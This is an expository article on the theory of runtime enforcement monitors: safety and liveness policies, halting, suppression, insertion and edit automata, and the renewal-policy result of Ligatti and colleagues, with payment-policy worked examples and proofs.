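# Runtime enforcement of non-safety policies: what a monitor can and cannot guarantee for software and learned controllers

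## What is a runtime enforcement monitor, and which policies are not safety policies?

A runtime enforcement monitor sits between a running program, called the target, and the world it acts on. Whenever the target requests an action, such as opening a file, sending a packet or making a payment, the monitor determines what happens. It can allow the action or stop the target, and more capable monitors can also drop single actions or insert their own. The purpose is to make all behavior visible from outside obey a stated policy, even if the target is faulty or hostile. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) count firewalls, virtual machines and operating systems among such monitors, along with any code inside an application that checks an input or warns the user before a dangerous file opens.

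A monitor's guarantees depend on how it can intervene. Around 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that monitors that can only halt the target enforce only safety policies, which require that nothing bad ever happens. Ligatti and colleagues proved that a monitor that can hold actions back and insert others, which they model as an edit automaton, enforces some policies that require something good to happen. Many researchers had thought Schneider's limit applied to all monitors.

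### Enforcing, detecting and proving

Some monitors form a separate layer, as an operating system does, and others sit inside the target. *Policy Enforcement via Program Monitoring* (Ligatti, 2006) presents Polymer, a system that inserts the monitor's code into a Java program when the program is compiled or loaded. Either way, the monitor must intercept every action that matters to the policy, and the target must not be able to tamper with the monitor. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) gives the example of an application with direct access to a hardware device. The monitor cannot intercept the application's use of the device, so it may be unable to enforce policies about that device.

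*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) distinguishes enforcement from two kinds of monitoring that stop short of it. In runtime verification, the monitor receives events and flags violations but leaves the program alone. In runtime adaptation, it changes the system in response to what it has observed, but the violation itself may still happen. An enforcing monitor acts as a proxy around the system and has to counter bad behaviour before that behaviour takes effect. If a program tries to send a confidential file to a stranger, a verification monitor logs the leak, an adaptation monitor might cut the program off from the network afterwards, and an enforcing monitor keeps the file from leaving.

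The older ideal is to prove a program correct before running it. A proof covers every possible run and adds no overhead at run time, but the number of states to examine explodes as programs grow, which is why Cassar treats monitoring as a compromise. Static analysis (examining the code without running it) is also limited in principle. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, whose results Ligatti summarises, showed that it can enforce exactly the decidable properties of programs. This narrow class includes whether a program halts within a hundred steps on a given input, but not, in general, whether it will ever perform a certain action. A monitor can easily prevent such an action by blocking it whenever the target program attempts it.

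A learned controller is a decision rule produced by machine learning rather than written by a programmer. Engineers put monitors, such as the "shields" used in reinforcement learning, around these controllers because they can seldom prove in advance how a controller will behave in every situation.

### Actions, runs and policies

An action is one observable step that the target attempts to perform, and a run is a finite or infinite sequence of actions. Ligatti and colleagues write A for the set of actions, A* for the set of finite runs, A^ω for the set of infinite runs and A^∞ for the set of all runs. The symbol · stands for the empty run, and σ′ ≼ σ means that the finite run σ′ is a prefix of σ.

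In their 2003 paper, the same three authors allowed only finite runs, reasoning that every real program eventually stops. This made some requirements trivial. For example, if all runs are finite, "the program terminates" is true of every run and rules out nothing. Their 2005 definitions therefore allow infinite runs.

A policy sorts runs into valid and invalid ones. In notation it is a predicate P̂ on A^∞, and a program whose set of possible runs is Σ satisfies the policy P exactly when each of those runs is valid:

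P(Σ) ⇔ ∀σ ∈ Σ: P̂(σ)

The papers call a requirement of this form a property and use "policy" for a wider class. Unless the text says otherwise, "policy" below means a property, which is checked on each run separately. A finite run is judged as though the target had stopped at the end of it. This matters because a real target may stop at any moment.

### Safety and liveness

Under a safety policy every violation shows at some finite point, and nothing that happens later can repair it:

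∀σ ∈ A^∞: ¬P̂(σ) ⇒ ∃σ′ ≼ σ: ∀τ ≽ σ′: ¬P̂(τ)

This means that every invalid run σ has a finite beginning σ′ such that every run τ that continues σ′ is also invalid. Access control is the standard example, since no later action can undo an unauthorized file read. Under a safety policy, every beginning of a valid run is valid, so a policy is not a safety policy if even one invalid run can be extended into a valid one.

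Liveness is the opposite case. However badly a finite run has gone, some continuation still makes it valid:

∀σ ∈ A*: ∃τ ≽ σ: P̂(τ)

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the first formal definition of liveness, with termination and guaranteed service (every request eventually receives an answer) among their examples. They justified the definition by arguing that if some finite run could not be extended to satisfy the policy, that run would be a bad thing the policy forbids, and the policy would be at least partly a safety policy. A non-safety policy is either pure liveness or a mixture of safety and liveness.

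Suppose a purchasing program has three actions: browse, pay and confirm. Its policy is that every pay must eventually be followed by a confirm, so a finite run is valid if it has no pay at all or no pay after its last confirm. This wording comes from *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theory of monitors for AI agents that use software tools. Earlier work has policies of the same form. Alpern and Schneider discuss it as "leads-to", and the 2003 paper on edit automata uses the example of a market where anyone who takes apples must pay for them.

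The policy is not a safety policy, because the run with a single pay is invalid but can be extended to pay; confirm, which is valid. It is a liveness policy, because appending one confirm to any finite run makes that run valid.

A stricter policy also forbids paying twice before a confirm. It is still not a safety policy, because a lone pay is invalid but a continuation can make it valid. It is no longer a liveness policy, because no continuation can make pay; pay valid.

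| Run | Every pay eventually confirmed | The same, and never two pays before a confirm |
|---|---|---|
| the empty run | valid | valid |
| pay | invalid, repairable | invalid, repairable |
| pay; confirm | valid | valid |
| pay; pay | invalid, repairable | invalid, beyond repair |
| pay; pay; confirm | valid | invalid, beyond repair |
| pay, then browse for ever | invalid | invalid |

The run in the last row breaks both policies, but an observer could not tell this at any finite point, because a confirm might still come next. A monitor that acts only once a violation is proven would therefore never act on this run.

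Adding a deadline does not turn the requirement into a safety policy. In the 2003 paper, Ligatti and colleagues consider the rule that a program must release a resource within ten steps of acquiring it. Once eleven steps pass without a release, nothing the program does later can correct the violation, which is the safety element. But a program that stops after eight steps without a release violates the rule, even though it could have complied by continuing and releasing the resource on the ninth. The rule therefore still has both safety and non-safety elements.

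### Every policy is a conjunction of the two

Alpern and Schneider proved that every policy judged run by run is the conjunction of a safety policy and a liveness policy. Their proof uses topology, where safety policies are the closed sets and liveness policies are the dense sets, but the construction can also be explained without topology.

Every policy P is the intersection of a safety policy S and a liveness policy L. S contains the runs whose every finite beginning has some continuation valid under P. It is a safety policy because any run outside S has a finite beginning with no valid continuation, so every extension of that beginning is also outside S. L contains the runs valid under P together with all runs outside S. If P allows some continuation of a finite run, that continuation is in L, and if P allows none, every continuation is outside S and therefore in L. Every finite run thus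 has a continuation in L, which makes L a liveness policy. Every run valid under P belongs to both S and L, and any run in both must be valid under P because the only other members of L are outside S.

For the stricter payment policy, S is "never pay twice before a confirm", and the original payment policy serves as the liveness half. The proof's L is slightly weaker because it also allows any run with a double payment, but S excludes those runs. A policy can therefore have more than one such decomposition.

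Alpern and Schneider stated the theorem only for infinite runs, treating a stopped program as one that repeats its final state forever. Ligatti notes that their definitions agree with his under this translation. They added that the only policy that is both safety and liveness is the one that accepts every run, and that any policy is the conjunction of two liveness policies if the system has at least two states. For example, "from some point on, only state a" and "from some point on, only state b" are both liveness policies, but no run satisfies both.

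### What it means to enforce a policy

Ligatti and colleagues model a monitor as a deterministic state machine with a set of states Q, a starting state q₀ and a computable transition function δ. At each step the machine reads the next action the target requests, moves to a new state and outputs at most one action. Outsiders observe only the output. The notation (q₀, σ) ⇓ τ means the monitor turns the requested run σ into the observable run τ.

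Soundness means that the output always obeys the policy. Transparency means that a run which already obeys the policy comes out unchanged, or at least equivalent. A monitor enforces P̂ when for every requested run σ there is an output τ such that

1. (q₀, σ) ⇓ τ,
2. P̂(τ), and
3. P̂(σ) ⇒ σ ≅ τ.

The first two conditions give soundness, and the first and third give transparency. The sign ≅ means that two runs are equivalent, and which runs count as equivalent depends on the system. On some systems, closing a file twice has the same effect as closing it once, and the order in which a program opens two files may not matter. The policy must treat equivalent runs the same way. In the strictest version, ≅ is equality, so the monitor must output every valid run unchanged.

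Soundness and transparency are each easy to achieve alone. A monitor that outputs nothing is sound for every policy that accepts the empty run, and a monitor that passes everything through is transparent for every policy. Achieving both is harder. Under the payment policy, the monitor must output `pay; confirm` unchanged but must not output `pay` alone, and both runs begin with the same request.

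Under this definition, when the requested run is invalid, any valid output is acceptable, however much it differs from what the target attempted. Some later work sets stricter requirements. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) studies monitors that correct the outputs of a black-box system in real time. It defines transparency as intervening no more than necessary, and it requires soundness at every instant between clock ticks as well as at the ticks themselves.

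### Requirements on sets of runs

Some requirements apply to a program's runs as a whole and cannot be checked on a single run. For example, a program that generates one cryptographic key per run may be required to distribute its keys uniformly over all its runs. A run that produces a key of all zeros is acceptable if the program meets this requirement, but it is evidence of a violation if the program produces the same key every time. The monitor observes the same sequence in both cases and, being deterministic, responds the same way. No verdict on that run could be right for both programs, which is why Ligatti and colleagues confine monitors of this kind to policies that can be judged one run at a time.

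Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, named and classified these wider requirements. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of runs that a system can produce. For example, "the mean response time over all runs is under one second" is a condition on the whole set, while "the mean response time in each run is under one second" can be checked one run at a time. Their main examples come from confidentiality, including noninterference, which requires that the commands of users with high clearance do not affect what users with low clearance observe. Judging one run against noninterference requires knowing whether the system also allows the corresponding run without those commands. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, adds knowledge and robustness to the requirements that involve comparing runs.

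Restricting a program's behaviour can make it violate a policy that it satisfied before. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that freely chooses whether to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Removing the first two options makes the system reveal the secret every time, although it does nothing it could not do before. This cannot happen with a policy that is judged run by run, because removing runs from a set of valid runs leaves only valid runs.

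The barrier is general but not absolute, because a monitor may have access to more than one run. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties*, Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022) studied requirements written in a temporal logic that quantifies over all runs. For a known number of parallel runs, they can construct a monitor by solving a game on a graph. When runs arrive one after another with no bound on their number, enforcement is undecidable in general, and their algorithms either handle only safety requirements or give partial guarantees.

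## What can a monitor enforce if it may only halt, only suppress or only insert?

Fred Schneider studied monitors that use the simplest intervention, halting the target. Such a monitor checks each action the target requests before it takes effect, passes it on unchanged if the policy permits it, and otherwise terminates the target. The check may depend on everything the target has done so far, so a halting monitor can enforce a rule such as "no network traffic after the program has read a private file". Ligatti and colleagues list several policies that researchers have enforced this way, including software fault isolation, which confines untrusted code to its own region of memory, and the Chinese Wall rule, under which someone who has read one client's files may not open a competitor's.

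### Halting monitors enforce only safety policies

A halting monitor has the transition function

δ : Q × A → Q ∪ {halt}

Suppose the monitor is in state q and the target requests action a. If δ(q, a) is a state q′, the monitor outputs a, moves to q′ and reads the next request. If δ(q, a) is halt, it outputs nothing and discards the rest of the run.

Schneider's result that these monitors enforce only safety policies already covered infinite runs. Ligatti and colleagues made the limit exact. They proved that some halting monitor enforces a computable policy P̂, with every valid run coming out unchanged, if and only if

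1. P̂ is a safety policy, and
2. P̂(·), meaning that the empty run is valid.

The payment policy, under which a confirm must eventually follow every pay, shows why a halting monitor can enforce only safety policies. Suppose the target requests its first pay. If the monitor accepts it, the target may stop there, and the output is a lone pay, which is invalid. If the monitor halts, the output is empty and therefore valid, but the target may have been about to request a confirm, in which case the monitor has reduced the valid run pay; confirm to nothing. The same happens to pay; browse; confirm and to every other valid run that starts with a pay. The monitor cannot treat the valid runs differently from the invalid one, because they are identical up to the moment when it has to respond.

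The general argument is similar. If a run σ is invalid, a sound monitor cannot output all of it, so it must halt at some action a, having output only σ′, the actions before a. Its output is then σ′ whatever the target would have done next. If any continuation of σ′; a were valid, the monitor would cut that run short and fail to be transparent. So σ has a finite beginning, σ′; a, that no continuation can make valid, as the definition of safety requires.

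This argument also applies to infinite runs. Under the policy "the program terminates", every finite run is valid and every infinite run is invalid. To enforce it, a halting monitor would have to stop a non-terminating program after some finite number of steps. But another program could behave identically up to that point and terminate one step later, and the monitor would stop that program too before it finished.

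Conversely, suppose P̂ is a computable safety policy that accepts the empty run. The monitor records what it has output and accepts the next action only if the extended run is still valid, so its output is valid at every moment. When it halts, no continuation of the requested run could have been valid, so it never cuts a valid run short.

Halting monitors can enforce slightly more on systems that treat different runs as equivalent. On these systems, a monitor may halt even when valid continuations exist, if they are all equivalent to what it has already output. Ligatti and colleagues think such broad equivalences are uncommon in practice and regard the theorem about safety policies as the better guide to what halting monitors can enforce.

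### The unsatisfiable policy and the limits of computation

Requiring the empty run to be valid excludes only one computable safety policy, the one that no run satisfies. If a safety policy rejects the empty run, the empty run must have a beginning that no continuation can repair. Its only beginning is itself, and every run continues the empty run, so every run is invalid. No monitor can enforce this policy, even one that can edit the run, because outputting no actions would also violate it. Earlier papers assumed that the empty run is valid, reasoning that not running a program is always acceptable. Ligatti and colleagues showed that the assumption is necessary.

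The word "computable" in the theorem excludes many more policies. For example, a policy might let a building controller open door n only if the nth program on a fixed list eventually halts. This is a safety policy, since a violation happens the moment a wrong door opens and nothing later can undo it. Yet no monitor can enforce it, because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts. Mahesh Viswanathan and others therefore added explicit computability conditions to Schneider's class, and Viswanathan showed that the resulting policies are the co-recursively enumerable ones. For such a policy, an algorithm can find any violation in finite time, but it may never be able to confirm that a program complies.

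The Schneider–Viswanathan class is only an upper bound on what monitors of this kind can enforce. Researchers took it to be the exact limit until *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compared monitoring with program rewriting. A rewriter transforms an untrusted program before it runs so that the program can no longer violate the policy. Building a monitor into a program is one way of rewriting it, so rewriting should be able to enforce every policy that a monitor can. The paper identified policies in the class that no rewriter can enforce and showed that no monitor can enforce them either. The policies that these monitors can enforce are those in the class that rewriters can also enforce.

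Their model also separates two reasons why a monitor may fail. It may be unable to observe the events that matter to the policy, and then no other mechanism restricted to the same events would succeed. Or it may observe enough but lack the computing power to prevent the violation, and then a different mechanism might succeed. Hamlen and colleagues assume that even a simple monitor can look at least one computational step ahead along every path the program might take, since otherwise it could not intercept a bad event before it occurred.

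### Dropping actions and adding them

Halting is drastic, and many practical monitors have gentler remedies. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) defines two kinds of monitor that each add one ability to halting, and considers only targets whose runs are finite.

A suppression automaton can drop an action and let the target continue. Besides the transition function δ, it has a function ω that assigns + or − to each pair of state and requested action. The automaton outputs the action if the sign is + and drops it if the sign is −. If δ is undefined for the pair, the automaton halts the target.

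An insertion automaton can add actions of its own. For some pairs of requested action and state, a function γ gives a finite sequence of actions to output and a new state. The monitor outputs this sequence before it handles the request, and can then accept the request, insert more actions or halt. It cannot drop a request and let the target continue.

What these monitors can enforce depends on which runs the target can produce. Bauer and colleagues call a system uniform if the target may request any finite sequence of actions, and so may stop after any action. A system is nonuniform if something rules out certain runs in advance. Java virtual machines are an example, because they type-check a program before running it and then monitor it as it runs.

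**A policy for a suppression automaton.** Suppose a target can acquire, use and release a resource, and an earlier analysis has established that it has only three possible runs:

- acquire; release
- acquire; use; release
- acquire; use; use; release

The operator published a limit of two uses but now finds that the system cannot handle the load, and wants to allow only one use without changing the published rule. The new policy allows at most one use per run and requires the target to release the resource. When the target requests a second use, the suppression automaton drops that request and then passes on the release, so the output is acquire; use; release. A halting monitor cannot do this, because if it stopped the target at the second use, the target would never release the resource.

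This monitor outputs the acquire immediately, even though an acquire alone violates the policy. This is safe only because the target never stops at that point. If the target could crash while holding the resource, the output would be invalid and a suppression automaton could not repair it.

Suppression is also useful where halting would suffice. Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2018), in *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions*, describe a server that should answer each request before it accepts another. A faulty version sometimes skips an answer and accepts another request. Their monitor lets the first request through and drops any others until an answer appears. The rule against two requests in a row is a safety policy, so a halting monitor could also enforce it, but only by shutting the server down. Aceto and colleagues proved that suppression monitors can enforce every policy written in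 the safety part of an expressive logic, and gave a procedure for generating the monitors automatically.

One policy for an insertion automaton is the earlier rule that a program must release a resource within ten steps of acquiring it. Because the program may stop early, Bauer and colleagues assume that every run ends with a special stop action that appears nowhere else. A programmer can arrange this by inserting the stop action before each point where the program exits.

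The monitor passes the acquire on and counts the steps that follow. There are then three cases:

- If the target releases the resource in time, the monitor adds nothing.
- If the target requests stop while it still holds the resource, the monitor inserts a release and ends the run.
- If the target reaches the limit without a release, the monitor inserts one there.

A target caught in a loop might never request another action that the monitor can observe. Bauer and colleagues suggest handling this case with a timer whose signal counts as a stop.

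The payment policy works the same way if the monitor can issue a confirm. The monitor passes each pay on immediately, and if stop arrives while a payment is unconfirmed, it inserts the missing confirm.

A suppression automaton cannot enforce the ten-step rule. It must pass on the acquire, because the target may go on to release the resource in time, but if the target then stops early, the monitor cannot supply the release. An insertion automaton can enforce every policy that a suppression automaton can. Where the suppression automaton would drop an action, the insertion automaton inserts a sequence that makes the output valid and then halts the target. In the example with the two uses, it would respond to the second use by inserting a release and halting the target.

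This substitution requires the monitor to work out a valid ending, which may be slow or even impossible to compute. It also ends the run, while a suppression automaton may need to remove only one action. Bauer and colleagues measure the difference by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one run into another. Each suppression adds one to the distance between the requested run and the output, but the insertion automaton's substitute ending can differ from the requested run by any amount.

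### Precise, effective and conservative enforcement

These papers use three standards of enforcement. All of them require soundness, and they differ in how the monitor must treat valid runs.

Under *precise enforcement*, a monitor may not delay any action of a valid sequence σ, even briefly. For every i, it must have output exactly the first i actions of σ by the time it has processed the first i requests.

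*Effective enforcement* is the standard defined earlier. A valid run must come out equal or equivalent in the end, with no condition on timing.

*Conservative enforcement* requires soundness alone. The monitor may alter or cut short a valid run as long as its output obeys the policy.

Suppose the target requests `pay` and then `confirm`. A precise monitor must output `pay` before it receives `confirm`. An effective monitor may output nothing until `confirm` arrives and then output both actions. A conservative monitor may never output either action.

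Conservative enforcement is easy to achieve and can be useful. Bauer and colleagues describe a conservative monitor for the apple market. If a customer takes apples and does anything else before paying, the monitor issues a warning and cancels the transaction, even though the customer might have paid a moment later. A monitor can also conservatively enforce requirements that cannot be judged from a single run. If a strict access-control rule guarantees that secrets do not leak, a monitor can enforce that rule instead, although it will also block some harmless programs.

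By 2005 Ligatti and colleagues had set aside both the precise and the conservative standards of enforcement. Conservative enforcement does not require transparency, and precise enforcement adds a timing requirement that soundness and transparency do not imply.

### Why precise enforcement allows only safety policies

Bauer and colleagues proved that, under this timing demand, suppression automata, insertion automata and even edit automata can precisely enforce only safety policies on a uniform system. The ability to suppress or insert actions therefore does not enlarge the set of policies a monitor can precisely enforce there.

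Their proof considers any policy that is not a safety policy. Since these runs are all finite, some invalid run τ must have a valid continuation τ; σ. Under the payment policy, τ can be a single pay and σ a single confirm. When the monitor has processed everything in τ except its last action and that last action now arrives, it has four options:

- It can accept the action. The target may then stop, and the output is τ, which is invalid.
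- It can suppress the action. The target may then go on to produce σ, in which case the monitor has failed to pass on part of a valid run in step.
- It can insert something. If the target goes on to produce σ, the monitor has changed a run that needed no change.
- It can halt the target, which destroys τ; σ just as a halting monitor does.

Every option fails for at least one of the two runs, and the monitor has to choose before it can tell which run the target will produce. An edit automaton might correct this later by reinserting a suppressed action, but by then it has already broken the timing rule.

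This proof relies on the target being able to stop at the end of τ. On a nonuniform system that may be impossible, which is why the monitors for acquire and release could succeed. Bauer and colleagues made this condition exact. If Σ is the set of runs that the target can produce, an insertion automaton can precisely enforce P̂ if and only if there is a function γₚ such that every invalid finite run σ meets one of these conditions:

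- ∀σ′ ∈ Σ: σ ≼ σ′ ⇒ ¬P̂(σ′), so that nothing the target can still do would make the run valid, or
- σ ∉ Σ and P̂(σ; γₚ(σ)), so that the target cannot stop at σ and the monitor has a valid ending ready.

For suppression automata, if a run is not beyond repair, the target must again be unable to stop at σ, and the monitor must also be able to make every possible continuation valid by dropping actions alone. Edit automata have the same condition as insertion automata, so the power to suppress adds nothing to the power to insert for precise enforcement. Either kind of monitor can enforce more than safety policies because of what an earlier analysis or a stop event guarantees about the target. There is no such guarantee if the program may crash at any moment.

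### Results for targets that always terminate

The table compares the four kinds of monitor on finite runs. It assumes computable policies that accept the empty run, and "effective" here requires the monitor to output every valid run unchanged. The results on precise enforcement come from Bauer and colleagues. In the last column, Ligatti and colleagues report the results for halting monitors and edit automata from their earlier work, and the other two results follow from the definitions.

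| Monitor | Precise, target may produce any finite run | Precise, some runs ruled out in advance | Effective, target may produce any finite run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting monitor | safety policies | fewest policies | safety policies |
| Suppression automaton | safety policies | more than a halting monitor | safety policies |
| Insertion automaton | safety policies | more than a suppression automaton | safety policies, and those where each repairable run has only one valid completion |
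| Edit automaton | safety policies | the same as an insertion automaton | every policy |

The looser timing of effective enforcement does not let a suppression automaton enforce more properties. The automaton can't restore an action it has dropped, so to leave a valid run unchanged, it must pass on every action as it arrives. Precise enforcement requires the same timing, so its limit applies here too.

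An insertion automaton can enforce slightly more, because it can output actions before the target requests them. Suppose that only the empty run and the run pay; confirm are valid. When the target requests a pay, the monitor can insert pay; confirm and halt. The output is correct whether or not the target would have confirmed. This does not work for the ordinary payment policy, which also accepts pay; browse; confirm. Once the monitor has output a confirm directly after the pay, it can no longer reproduce the run with browse in between.

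An edit automaton has neither limitation. It can hold back the pay action and release it unchanged when a confirm arrives, whatever the target does in the meantime. On finite runs, this ability is enough to enforce every computable policy that accepts the empty run. For targets that may run forever, Ligatti and colleagues proved a narrower guarantee that covers renewal policies. Under a renewal policy, an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are valid.

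## How does a monitor enforce a non-safety policy by holding actions back?

Ligatti and colleagues gave a general method for building an edit automaton that enforces a policy by holding actions back. The method works for every computable renewal policy that accepts the empty run, and edit automata can enforce almost no other policies.

### The two rules of an edit automaton

An edit automaton has a set of states Q, a starting state q₀ and a transition function

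δ : Q × A → Q × (A ∪ {·})

Given the current state and the action that the target requests next, δ returns a new state together with either one action or the empty sequence. Suppose the automaton is in state q and the pending request is a. It then follows one of two rules:

- Insert: if δ(q, a) = (q′, a′), the automaton outputs a′ and moves to q′. The request a stays pending, so the automaton looks at it again in its next step.
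- Suppress: if δ(q, a) = (q′, ·), the automaton outputs nothing, discards the request a and moves to q′.

An earlier version of the model also let the automaton insert a whole sequence, accept a request or halt the target in a single step. Ligatti and colleagues dropped these moves because the two rules can reproduce them. To accept a, the automaton first inserts a, moving to a state qₐ that records this, and then suppresses the request:

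δ(q, a) = (qₐ, a), followed by δ(qₐ, a) = (q′, ·)

To halt the target, the automaton enters a state h in which δ(h, a) = (h, ·) for every action a. The target may keep making requests, but none of them has any effect outside. An edit automaton can therefore do everything a halting monitor can.

Both rules need a pending request, so once the target has stopped and the automaton has dealt with the last request, the automaton can do nothing more. An insertion, however, leaves the request pending, so the automaton can keep inserting actions forever without reading another request.

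### Holding actions until the run is valid

The monitor keeps a record of what it has output and a buffer of what it is holding. Both start empty. For each request a, it does the following:

1. It adds a to the end of the buffer.
2. It checks whether the output so far, followed by the buffer, is a valid run.
3. If so, it outputs the buffered actions in order and empties the buffer. If not, it outputs nothing and waits for the next request.

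Under the payment policy, a finite run is valid if no `pay` occurs after the last `confirm`. The monitor handles the run `browse; pay; browse; confirm` as follows.

| Request | Is the requested run valid so far? | Buffer after this step | Output at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| browse | yes | empty | browse |
| pay | no | pay | nothing |
| browse | no | pay; browse | nothing |
| confirm | yes | empty | pay; browse; confirm |

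The monitor outputs browse; pay; browse; confirm, as requested. If the target had stopped after the second browse, the monitor would have output only the first browse, which is valid. The monitor holds back the second browse, although it is harmless, because releasing it before the pay would change the order of a valid run.

While the monitor holds the pay action in a buffer, it reports to the target that the payment has gone through. Ligatti and colleagues compare this to a database transaction, where the system writes the intended changes to a separate file and applies them only when the transaction completes. A virtual machine can do the same by running a series of actions in isolation and exposing their effects once the series is valid. Both methods require actions that can be delayed. The monitor can't hold back an email, for example, if the target needs the reply before it continues.

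Translating the procedure into the two rules takes some bookkeeping, because an edit automaton outputs only one action per step. Its state is a triple (τ, σ, f). Here τ is the output so far, σ is the buffer, and the flag f is 1 while the automaton is emptying the buffer and 0 otherwise. The starting state is (·, ·, 0). When the pending request is a, the transition function is:

| Flag | Condition | Output | New state |
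|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | τ; σ; a is invalid | nothing (suppress a) | (τ, σ; a, 0) |
| 0 | τ; σ; a is valid, and σ; a = a′; σ′ | a′ | (τ; a′, σ′, 1) |
| 1 | σ = a′; σ′ | a′ | (τ; a′, σ′, 1) |
| 1 | σ is empty | nothing (suppress a) | (τ, ·, 0) |

In the example, the automaton handles the final request in four steps. It inserts the pay, browse and confirm actions, then suppresses the requested confirm, which it has already output.

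During this release, an observer briefly sees a pay without its confirm. This is not a violation under the definition of enforcement, which applies to the complete output, and the automaton finishes the release before it reads another action from the target. Ligatti and colleagues remark that a practical monitor would insert such a sequence in one step. If the monitor can crash partway through, however, the guarantee requires the release to be atomic, meaning it happens completely or not at all.

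This monitor inserts only actions that the target has requested. Unlike the insertion automaton for the payment policy, it doesn't need a stop signal or the authority to issue a confirm itself. However, nobody outside sees the pay until the confirm arrives.

Other edit automata can enforce the same policies. *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?* (Bielova and Massacci, 2008) compares the buffering construction with the automaton that Ligatti and colleagues drew by hand for their apple market. When a customer pays and then browses, the hand-drawn automaton outputs the browse action immediately and holds only the payment, while the constructed one holds both. Bielova and Massacci found that the two automata produce the same output on valid runs, apart from the order of taking and paying, but can differ widely on invalid ones.

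### Renewal policies

On finite runs, the monitor always gives a correct result. When the target stops, the monitor has released either the whole run, if it was valid, or its longest valid beginning. An infinite run has no end at which the monitor can make a final check, so the result depends on how often the monitor empties the buffer.

A monitor that releases held actions whenever the run so far is valid can release too much. Under the policy "the program terminates", every finite run is valid, so the monitor releases each action as soon as it arrives. If the program never terminates, the monitor outputs its entire infinite run, which is invalid. The monitor can also release too little. If a policy accepts an infinite run but rejects all its beginnings from some point on, the monitor holds everything after that point forever and cuts a valid run short.

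Renewal policies are the ones for which neither failure can occur. Ligatti and colleagues define them by counting valid beginnings:

∀σ ∈ A^ω: P̂(σ) ⇔ {σ′ ≼ σ | P̂(σ′)} is an infinite set

Their proofs use a second form, which avoids infinite sets:

∀σ ∈ A^ω: P̂(σ) ⇔ (∀σ′ ≼ σ: ∃τ ≼ σ: σ′ ≼ τ ∧ P̂(τ))

In this form, an infinite run is valid exactly when every finite beginning σ′ lies within some valid finite beginning τ. This is equivalent to requiring that the run have infinitely many valid beginnings. If it has infinitely many, they include arbitrarily long ones, because a run has only one beginning of each length, so every σ′ lies within a valid one. Conversely, if every beginning lies within a valid one, then extending any valid beginning by the run's next action gives a beginning that lies within a longer valid one. Repeating this step gives infinitely many valid beginnings.

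The payment policy is a renewal policy. If a confirm follows every pay in an infinite run, the run has infinitely many valid beginnings. When the run contains infinitely many pays, it also contains infinitely many confirms, and every beginning that ends in a confirm is valid. When it contains finitely many pays, every beginning is valid once the last pay has its confirm. In an invalid infinite run, some pay is never confirmed, and no beginning that includes that pay is valid. For example, the only valid beginning of "pay, then browse forever" is the empty run.

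The prefixes of a valid run may switch between invalid and valid forever, as those of pay; confirm; pay; confirm; … do. This is impossible under a safety policy, where every prefix of a valid run is valid.

The definition places no condition on finite runs, so a designer can declare any set of them valid. Exactly one renewal policy agrees with that choice, because the verdicts on finite runs determine the verdicts on infinite ones. If a system produces only finite runs, every policy is a renewal policy, which matches the earlier result for targets that always terminate.

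Every safety policy is also a renewal policy. Under a safety policy, every finite beginning of a valid infinite run is valid, so the run has infinitely many valid beginnings. An invalid infinite run has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair, so only the finitely many shorter beginnings can be valid. When the buffering monitor enforces a safety policy, it releases each action immediately until the first violation and suppresses everything afterwards. Its output is the same as a halting monitor's, with no added delay.

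### Why the construction works

Ligatti and colleagues proved that if P̂ is a computable renewal policy and P̂(·) holds, some edit automaton enforces P̂ and outputs every valid run unchanged. Their proof needs an exact meaning for (q₀, σ) ⇓ τ when the runs are infinite. It requires that

1. everything the automaton has output at any moment while processing σ is a beginning of τ, and
2. the automaton outputs every finite beginning of τ after finitely many steps.

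The proof relies on an invariant that holds whenever the automaton is ready for a new request. In a state (τ, σ, 0), the automaton has processed exactly τ; σ and output exactly τ, and τ is the longest valid prefix of τ; σ.

This holds at the start, when both parts are empty, because the empty run is valid. Suppose a new request a arrives. If τ; σ; a is invalid, the automaton adds a to the buffer, and τ is still the longest valid beginning. If τ; σ; a is valid, the automaton outputs σ; a and reaches the state (τ; σ; a, ·, 0). The longest valid beginning is now the entire run, all of which has been output. The statement therefore holds after every request.

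Call the complete requested run ρ. There are four cases:

- ρ is finite and valid. Its longest valid beginning is ρ itself, so the automaton outputs ρ.
- ρ is finite and invalid. The automaton outputs the longest valid beginning of ρ, which may be the empty run.
- ρ is infinite and invalid. Because P̂ is a renewal policy, only finitely many beginnings of ρ are valid. The automaton outputs the longest of these and suppresses everything that follows.
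- ρ is infinite and valid. Every finite beginning of ρ lies within a valid one, and the automaton outputs each valid beginning when it reaches it. It therefore outputs every finite beginning of ρ and nothing else, so (q₀, ρ) ⇓ ρ.

The output is valid in all four cases, and valid runs come out unchanged, as the theorem requires.

The automaton applies P̂ only to the finite run so far. The renewal condition ensures that these checks give the right result, so the automaton never has to determine whether an infinite run is valid. It also doesn't predict what the target will do, and it buffers actions without determining whether they will ever be released.

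### The exact boundary

The theorem gives a sufficient condition. To find out whether edit automata can also enforce policies that don't meet it, we can consider any edit automaton that enforces a policy and leaves valid runs unchanged.

First, suppose an infinite run σ has infinitely many valid beginnings. The target might stop at the end of any of them, and the automaton would then have to output exactly that beginning. So by the time the automaton has processed a valid beginning, it must have output all of it. Over the whole run it outputs all of σ, so σ must be valid.

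Suppose a valid infinite run σ has only finitely many valid beginnings, and let β be the longest. Suppose also that the automaton has read beyond β and is waiting for another request. Its output so far must be a beginning of σ, because the target may be producing σ, and it must be valid, because the target may stop. No beginning of σ longer than β is valid, so the automaton cannot output anything beyond β as long as it keeps returning to read requests.

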